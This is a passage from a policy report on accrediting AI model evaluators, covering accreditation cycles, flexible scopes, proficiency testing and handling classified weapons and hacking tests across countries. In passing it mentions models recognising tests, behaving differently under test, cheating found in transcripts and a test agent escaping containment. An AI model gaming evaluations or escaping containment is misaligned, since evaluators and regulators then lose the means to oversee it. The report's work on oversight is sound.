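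ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, limits an accreditation cycle, which runs from one full decision to the next, to five years (ISO/IEC, 2017). On-site assessments may be no more than two years apart, though an accreditation body may replace a visit with another technique, such as a remote assessment, if it can justify the choice. The accreditation body must reassess the laboratory against every requirement before the cycle ends.

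Some bodies visit more often. UKAS, the British body, assesses organisations every year and fully reassesses them every fourth year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), which covers certifiers of management systems, allows terms of up to five years but requires annual assessments. ANAB can grant a shorter term to a certifier that needs closer monitoring.

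Even the difference between four and five years has made accreditation harder to harmonise. One international rule told accreditation bodies to decide how many of a certifier's audits to watch in each cycle, so a body with a longer cycle could watch fewer each year. The question in European Accreditation's *Accreditation Cycle for MD17* (2018) suggested that bodies with five-year cycles should watch 20% more audits. (It would take 25% to match the yearly rate.)

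UKAS estimates that a first accreditation takes 6 to 12 months. Adding a test to an existing scope is not much quicker. According to The Biomedical Scientist, a British magazine for medical laboratory staff, the wait between application and assessment is three months or more. The laboratory then usually has another three months to send evidence that it has corrected any faults, and UKAS generally needs a further two to four weeks to make its final decision. The whole process takes about seven months if the laboratory uses all the time it has. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, allows itself six months from receiving a complete application, and six more if it finds faults, according to its *Accreditation extension* (2017).

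The first AI evaluators would probably wait longer for accreditation. UKAS's *Extending or amending accreditation* says that requests in areas where UKAS has never offered accreditation are likely to go through a separate, longer development process.

Writing an international standard takes longer. Under rules that came into force in October 2026, ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee may spend up to 24 months on preliminary work before the 36 months begin, and member countries normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. A standard could therefore take more than six years to reach its final vote without missing a deadline. The limit also excludes the time laboratories spend comparing their results on a draft method, a step that any serious method for testing AI would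 need.

ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a commentary by a long-standing member of the committee on information security, predicts that the new deadlines will make some standards less polished. It also points out that countries could deliberately delay a project until it misses its deadline. The commentator admits to a somewhat jaundiced view, but this tactic would suit a state that did not want a common method for testing cyber capabilities.

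A new standard can go five years before its first review, and later reviews can be up to 12 years apart. The previous edition of ISO/IEC 17011, IEC (2004), lasted 13 years, and a 2023 review left the current one, ISO (2017), unchanged. This pace suits general standards, because a laboratory's duty to keep records and validate its methods did not change when language models appeared, but it would not suit a standard that specified tasks or prompts. ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency or publish a standard as a database when it needs frequent changes, and a standard method for AI tests would need one of these arrangements.

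### Seventeen changes of leader

Model releases follow a much shorter calendar. Epoch AI found that the median leader among the most capable models stayed on top for about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. The lead changed 17 times in that period, or roughly 0.6 times a month. The table applies this rate to the steps of the accreditation calendar. It includes the current peer evaluation rules, which IAF/ILAC published in September 2025 and made compulsory 18 months later.

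| Step | Time | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a test to a scope in the UK, with faults to correct | About 7 months | 4 |
| First accreditation in the UK | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 7 |
| Peer evaluation rules, from publication to compulsory use | 18 months | 11 |
| Longest gap between on-site assessments | 2 years | 15 |
| International standard, from accepted proposal to final vote | Up to 3 years, or 4 with an extension | 22, or 29 |
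| Longest accreditation cycle | 5 years | 36 |

Suppose an evaluator began a five-year cycle in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. With the longest gaps the standard permits, assessors would have returned in December 2023 and December 2025, and the cycle would end in December 2026. Assessors on the first visit would have had no reason to ask about agents, harnesses with internet access or models that recognise tests. Unless the evaluator had applied to extend its scope, its accreditation would still describe the work it did in 2021. UKAS cautions that accreditation does not guarantee an organisation will maintain a particular level of competence.

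An evaluator needs a new method when its tasks become too easy, when somebody finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities, or when models begin to behave differently under test. A new top model does not by itself make the old method obsolete, just as the laboratory in Vietnam tests each season's new toys for lead in the same way.

Hard task sets have lasted longer than leading models, though not by much. The best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported 14 months later that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the same standard harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Neither benchmark measures dangerous capabilities, and tests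 of those may become outdated at a different rate.

If a task set lasts about 14 months, annual assessments would roughly keep up, but assessments every two years would not. The wait to add a test matters more, because an evaluator that applied the day its new tasks were ready and waited the full seven months could use them under accreditation for only the second half of their useful life.

### Changing methods without asking first

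Accreditation bodies can already shorten this wait by granting flexible scopes. A laboratory with a fixed scope must apply before it can report a new or changed test as accredited, while one with a flexible scope may add or modify methods within a stated field without asking first. According to BMTA, accreditation bodies introduced flexible scopes to make accreditation more agile for testing and calibration laboratories. In the UK, a laboratory applies for a flexible scope as it would for any other extension, so it goes through the long procedure once instead of for every change.

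The cyber team's hypothetical scope names version 1.0 of its procedure. Once new models solved nearly all 100 tasks, the team would have to write a harder version 2.0 and apply again. Under a flexible scope for "tasks in which a model exploits a flaw in one isolated computer", it could use version 2.0 as soon as it had validated the new tasks. It would still need permission to test attacks on networks of several machines, which that scope does not cover.

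Accreditation bodies mostly check changes made under a flexible scope after the team has made them. ISO/IEC 17011 requires these bodies to have a documented procedure for flexible scopes, which must specify how the list of items, properties and methods is kept up to date and how people can obtain it. Before the accreditation body granted a flexible scope, an assessor would examine the team's rules on who may propose a change, what evidence it needs and who approves it. At later visits, assessors would check whether the team had followed those rules for a sample of the methods added since the last visit. If it had not, the accreditation body could return it to a fixed scope, but governments might already have relied on several reports that used a badly validated method.

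Countries would give up some comparability, because two evaluators with identical flexible scopes could be using different tasks. The official in country B would know which field the evaluator works in but would have to check its current list to see which tasks it uses. The Common Criteria members had a similar problem with broad assurance levels.

A bridging test would recover part of the loss. Whenever the team replaced its tasks, it would run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both scores. The model would need to be an older open-weight one, since a current model would solve nearly everything in version 1.0 and the comparison would not be very informative.

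### Accrediting the process of validation

An accreditor could go further and stop listing methods altogether. It would instead accredit the evaluator's process for designing and validating tests, on the reasoning that this process will go out of date more slowly than any particular test.

Many evaluators tailor their tests to each client. In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a car maker worried that an AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covered the risk, so her company had to devise a test. She adds that she helps clients define good performance in every project.

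To assess such a process, an accreditor could choose a few recent methods and examine what claim each was meant to support and what evidence shows that it did. It could ask what result would have led the evaluator to abandon each method, and whether the evaluator had ever abandoned one. As a harder check, the accreditor could give the evaluator a reference model with an unfamiliar planted property and two weeks to design a test for it.

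This demands more from assessors, who would have to judge whether a new design is good instead of checking whether a team had followed an old one. Their knowledge also goes out of date. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to observe each assessor at work at least every three years, and lets them wait longer if there is enough evidence that the assessor remains competent. At the recent rate, the leading model would change 22 times in three years.

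This remedy reduces comparability more than any of the others. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, warns in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that numbers are hard to compare across firms if every firm invents its own test. The institutes' different scores on the reading test support his warning.

How much this matters depends on what country B's law requires. If the law bars models that solve 65% or more of a set of tasks, B needs evaluators who use those tasks. If it requires an expert judgement on whether a model would help an amateur with dangerous biology, the evaluator's ability to design a sound test for the latest model may matter more.

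### Assessments triggered by events

ISO/IEC 17011 already lets accreditation bodies carry out extraordinary assessments after complaints, changes or anything else that may affect an organisation's ability to meet accreditation requirements. Accreditation bodies could agree in advance on a list of such events for AI evaluators. The list might include a new leading model solving more than 90% of an evaluator's tasks, a published technique that raises scores sharply, a test agent escaping its containment, or the departure of an evaluator's only specialist in a field.

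A new leading model should not be enough to trigger an assessment. The lead changed 17 times in 28 months, or about seven times a year, so if each change triggered an assessment of every evaluator, an accreditation system with 30 evaluators would need about 220 extra assessments a year. UKAS aims to arrange a first visit in about three months, by which time another model would probably have taken the lead. Events that show an evaluation method has stopped working would be rarer, and an assessor could deal with many of them remotely by reading the validation file for the replacement method.

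Somebody also has to notice when an evaluator's tasks have become too easy. The evaluator may prefer not to report it, especially if it would have to stop issuing accredited reports until it had replaced the tasks. Accreditors could check this, since evaluators' scores for recent models are often public.

Event-triggered assessments are compatible with cross-border recognition only if accreditors respond to the same events. If one country's accreditor reassessed its evaluators after a new technique appeared and another's did not, their accreditations would look equivalent but rest on evidence of different ages. A technical committee of the international arrangement could adopt a common list of triggering events. Under IAF/ILAC rules, accreditation bodies are already expected to notify their group when they depart from such committees' decisions on best practice. A longer list would keep evaluators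 more current but leave more room for accreditors to disagree about whether an event had occurred.

### More frequent proficiency tests

Proficiency tests can be more frequent than visits because assessors don't have to travel. If rounds were quarterly, the leading model would change about twice between them, compared with 15 times during the longest gap between visits. Each round could include a recent model.

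Small rounds give little evidence on their own, since by the earlier calculation a test needs about 23 models with planted properties to separate good evaluators from guessers. With six models a quarter, an accreditor could judge each evaluator on its last 24, with a pass mark of 17. Suppose an evaluator that is usually right 80% of the time fails to keep up with new models and its verdicts become no better than guesses. After one bad quarter, it would still have about 17 correct answers out of 24 (14.4 from the earlier rounds and 3 from the latest). After two, it would have between 15 and 16 and would probably fail. The accreditor would notice within about six months, which is much sooner than two years, but the leading model would have changed several times by then.

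If each round took one week, four rounds a year would take up nearly a tenth of a team's working time. The provider would also need 24 new models a year, because reference items become outdated and their answers leak.

Frequent tests could make evaluators in different countries more comparable, provided they all took the same test. If each country ran its own rounds, passing might be much easier in one country than in another. But if the provider scored a shared test against the participants' consensus, evaluators would have a strong reason to copy one another's harnesses every quarter.

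### Assessing developers every six months

The FRONTIER AI Act's six-monthly assessments of very large developers would keep the evidence about those developers more current, but they would not check the competence of the people who produced it. They could still help accreditors, who could inspect new work from each evaluator twice a year instead of relying on a demonstration arranged for their visit.

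Assessment at fixed intervals suits model releases poorly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model needs review whenever its developer deploys an updated version. If a developer released four versions a year at regular intervals, an assessment every six months that tested only the current version would miss half of them. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment, using incident reports and evidence from real-world use, which would catch some problems in untested versions.

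Different intervals in different countries would also make results harder to compare. Illinois will require yearly audits, while another country might require a test at each release. An American report from January could then describe M1.0 while a European one from April described M1.1. If the European report gave a higher score for cyber capability, a regulator could not tell whether the model had improved or the European evaluator had prompted it better. Rules that tied tests to releases would have evaluators everywhere test the same version, but in the earlier illustration this takes forty reports a year, compared with twenty for testing every six months.

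## Test content that states keep secret

Accreditors need to see an evaluator's tests, but it may be illegal or dangerous to show them tests of whether a model can help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or advanced hacking. Governments care more about these fields than about most others. The official in country B could tolerate some doubt about how well M1 summarises documents, but hardly any about whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

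Secrecy can shut out the assessor who examines an evaluator, the foreign peers who watch that assessor at work, or both. Its extent and the reasons for it vary by field. The law restricts much information about nuclear weapons. Much biological and chemical test material draws on published science, but evaluators keep it private because a compiled set of questions with correct answers could help an attacker. In hacking, evaluators publish many of their tasks, but the US government keeps its own benchmark secret.

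### Laws that shut out a foreign assessor

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who reads classified information to have a security clearance, a signed confidentiality agreement and a need to know. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so a Norwegian assessor normally could not get one to examine an American evaluator. The US government can share classified information with an allied government under a security agreement, but an evaluator cannot decide to share it.

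The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 adds a stricter category, Restricted Data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without any official's decision. A private evaluator who wrote an accurate answer key for a nuclear weapons test might create Restricted Data without ever having seen a government document, though the courts have never settled whether the Act applies to people who work only from public sources. The United States can share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement. Its broadest such agreement, with the United Kingdom, dates from 1958, and the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024.

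Export rules also apply to unclassified information. If an American evaluator shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign visitor in Washington, US law treats this as an export to the visitor's country (a "deemed export"), and the evaluator may need a licence. The rules do not cover published information or visitors who are permanent residents of the United States.

British law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Under the Export Control Order 2008, an evaluator needs a licence to send listed technology abroad, including by email, but a foreign assessor can usually read it in London without one. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence or intelligence. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation controls listed technology that leaves the Union, but most of it can move freely between member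 states, so a Polish assessor would have an easier time in Germany than a British one. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so even the AI Office might not get to see a national agency's AI tests on nuclear topics.

### When the model itself needs a licence

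On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including people who had no interest in secret tests.

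Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the order departed from the department's earlier position. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court.

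The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the restrictions had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Accreditation would not have helped an evaluator in any country test the two models while they were switched off.

An exemption that the department granted on 26 June let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. A standing exemption for accredited evaluators could take the same form, and accreditation would give the department a ready-made list of whom to exempt.

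### How governments test in these fields now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce. When the taskforce began in 2024, its members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. The taskforce therefore combines people who hold nuclear clearances with people who understand language models.

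An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the security agencies a larger role in testing AI models for cyber capabilities. It calls for a classified benchmark of those capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention sharing them with allied governments.

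Outsiders know little about how this works. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A non-profit that had sued for the documents then reached an agreement with the administration, which still declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

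The secrecy has spread to civilian testing. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the renamed centre is still publishing nothing and has no permanent head. The summary is thin evidence, but it fits the earlier reports. A foreign government that relied on CAISI's published work to decide whether to trust it can no longer do so.

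The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. This would give the secret benchmark an independent check like the one accreditation gives a laboratory. But the check would be purely American, and would reassure country B only if B trusted the whole American system.

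The UK's AI Security Institute also works with defence and intelligence bodies, but it publishes more. In April it reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A reader abroad can calculate from those numbers that the true success rate plausibly lies between about 7% and 65%. But the reader cannot tell whether the simulated network resembles a real one, which an assessor would most need to check.

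In 2024 the American and British governments agreed to share information on models' capabilities and risks, run joint tests and exchange staff. They do not seem to have published the terms on which their institutes exchange classified results. British access also depends on the developers. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations before its September release but not to the British institute. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. It may have been an isolated case, since the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Even so, an arrangement that relied on close allies testing the same models could fail even if both governments kept their promises.

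### What Canada's institute would disclose

The international network of institutes has discussed how to report on sensitive tests. UK AISI summarises the Canadian institute's approach as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government published in a series of posts by network members, gives the details. Its advice does not bind the other institutes.

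The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator would keep its weapons and hacking questions out of public reports. It would still explain how it wrote and validated them, and add descriptive data and perhaps some artificial examples.

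This would help the official in country B interpret a report. An accreditor could also use it to check whether qualified people had written the questions and whether others had checked the answers. But it could not find a wrong answer in the key, and the faulty reference tasks in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show that expert-written questions do contain such errors. Finding them requires reading the questions, so the accreditor would have to belong to the Canadian institute's group of trusted bodies. The institute does not name accreditation bodies among its examples, though they could reasonably count as independent oversight organisations.

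Contamination gives evaluators another reason to keep even harmless questions secret. The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large proportion of any test set, because developers could use published questions to generate similar training data. It says evaluators still disagree on how much to withhold.

### Five possible arrangements

The table compares ways of dealing with secret tests. B is the accepting state, as before.

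| Arrangement | What B takes on trust | States outside the alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Public tier and closed tier | That public scores are a guide to the secret ones | Full part in the public tier only |
| Cleared peers from allied countries | The peers' judgement, if B did not send any | Excluded |
| Sealed test kit | That the hidden questions and answers are sound | Could take part if they help to design the kit |
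| Pass or fail without evidence | Nearly everything | Would get verdicts from rivals |
| Leaving the fields out | Nothing from abroad | Must test for themselves or go without |

Accreditation could have a public tier and a closed tier. An accreditor can check much of what ISO/IEC 17025 requires without seeing secret material, including staff training, records of the test harness, whether tuning tasks are kept separate from scored ones, and how transcripts are read for cheating. If the same team runs public and secret tests, accreditation for the public tests is fair evidence of how carefully it runs the secret ones. Only the secret questions, and how well they indicate real danger, would need an assessor with security clearance.

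Country A could strengthen the evidence by running both tiers on the same ten models and publishing how closely the rankings agree. That agreement could weaken later, particularly if a developer trained a model on the public tasks. Country A would then have to repeat the comparison with new models.

A government could let a foreign assessor with a security clearance examine its secret tests. For example, a British assessor could examine an American team's tests, with each government vouching for its own citizen's clearance. The EU already does something similar for equipment that encrypts its classified information. One member state's authority evaluates the product, and a qualified authority from another member state evaluates it again.

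A shortage of suitable people would limit this arrangement more than the law would. If one in ten of a field of 300 held the right clearance, the evaluators and their assessors would all have to come from the same 30 people, most of whom would know each other. The allies might also share blind spots. Still, a check by a second government's cleared experts would be better than none, and close allies could begin with biology, where most of the material is sensitive but not classified.

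*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about joint work between Britain and the EU. Its table of possible joint work puts evaluations that need highly sensitive information under "separation", meaning that each side should work alone. It also suggests accrediting evaluation developers consistently and mutually recognising results. Together, these proposals would amount to recognising a partner's secret result based on the partner's general competence.

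Arms control has a precedent for measuring something that the inspector may not see. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that could examine a container of secret nuclear material and show only a green or red light. Britain and Norway later developed such a device together, so that a state without nuclear weapons could trust the result. To build trust, the parties can make several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection and let the visitors take another apart. No treaty has made routine use of these devices.

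A sealed AI test would put the secret questions, the grader and the model in a protected part of a computer, known as a secure enclave, and release only the score. The model has to be inside because the developer, who normally runs it, could otherwise read every question as it arrived. B's engineers could inspect the software that runs the test, but would have to trust A about the questions.

The technology for sealed tests is not ready for regular use. Charnock and colleagues say that secure enclaves still need all parties online at once and that such tools must become more efficient on very large computations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began work with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. A sealed test also stops evaluators from reading the transcripts, where they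 usually find cheating and broken tasks. A cleared person would have to read a sample, which brings back part of the staffing problem.

B could accept A's verdict of pass or fail without further detail. But the value of a pass depends on what share of dangerous models the test catches, and A would keep that secret, so B could not tell a strong test from a weak one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and A's test catches 80% of these and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 dangerous and 810 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 30%, 70 dangerous models pass and the chance is 8%, only slightly below the 10% B started with.

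B could check this without seeing the test by sending A several unlabelled models whose abilities B already knows and comparing A's verdicts with the right answers, as the OPCW does with its control samples. By the earlier calculation, 23 models would usually be enough to expose an evaluator that was guessing. This could work for hacking, where B could use older open-weight models that it had measured itself. It would be reckless for nuclear or biological weapons if somebody had to plant the dangerous knowledge in the models first. A's motives also matter, because it may want its own developers to pass and their foreign competitors to fail.

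States could restrict recognition to fields that outsiders can inspect, much as members of the Common Criteria arrangement may refuse a certificate for products that protect classified information. Of the four risks in the EU code, recognition would then include loss of control, harmful manipulation and the more routine part of hacking. The accreditation mark would cover only what accreditors had checked. But B would have to test for weapons risks itself, and most states lack both the people and the access to do so.

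Beyond the United States and Britain, the only realistic choice is probably to leave nuclear weapons out of the accreditation scheme. Biology and hacking are better candidates for two tiers, since outsiders can inspect more of the work.

### China and other states outside the alliances

China is not among the network's ten members, though it has its own AI safety institute. Chinese evaluators could qualify for a public tier through the ordinary arrangement between accreditation bodies, which includes China's. Clearance requirements would keep them out of the closed tier, and American rules on military technology deny licences for China as a matter of policy.

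American or European assessors could not expect to inspect a Chinese laboratory's weapons tests either. China has its own state secrets law, and its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners, even inside China.

India, Brazil and South Africa would also be outside the closed tier unless they signed security agreements with the states inside it. Kenya belongs to the network but might still be excluded, because taking part in joint tests doesn't entitle its staff to see an ally's classified material. These countries could end up relying on verdicts from the governments whose companies sell the models. That would largely contradict the September call for trusted evaluation in every region, which Kenya and South Africa signed.

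A jointly written sealed kit is the only one of the five arrangements that rivals could share on equal terms. Each side would write half the questions and receive a separate score for each half. If a model solved 60% of the Chinese questions and 20% of the American ones, both governments would know that the gap needed explaining, even though neither could read the other's half. Both would also have to let the kit run on their own developers' unreleased models. Hacking would be the most plausible first subject, because each side could write useful test tasks without drawing on its most valuable secrets.
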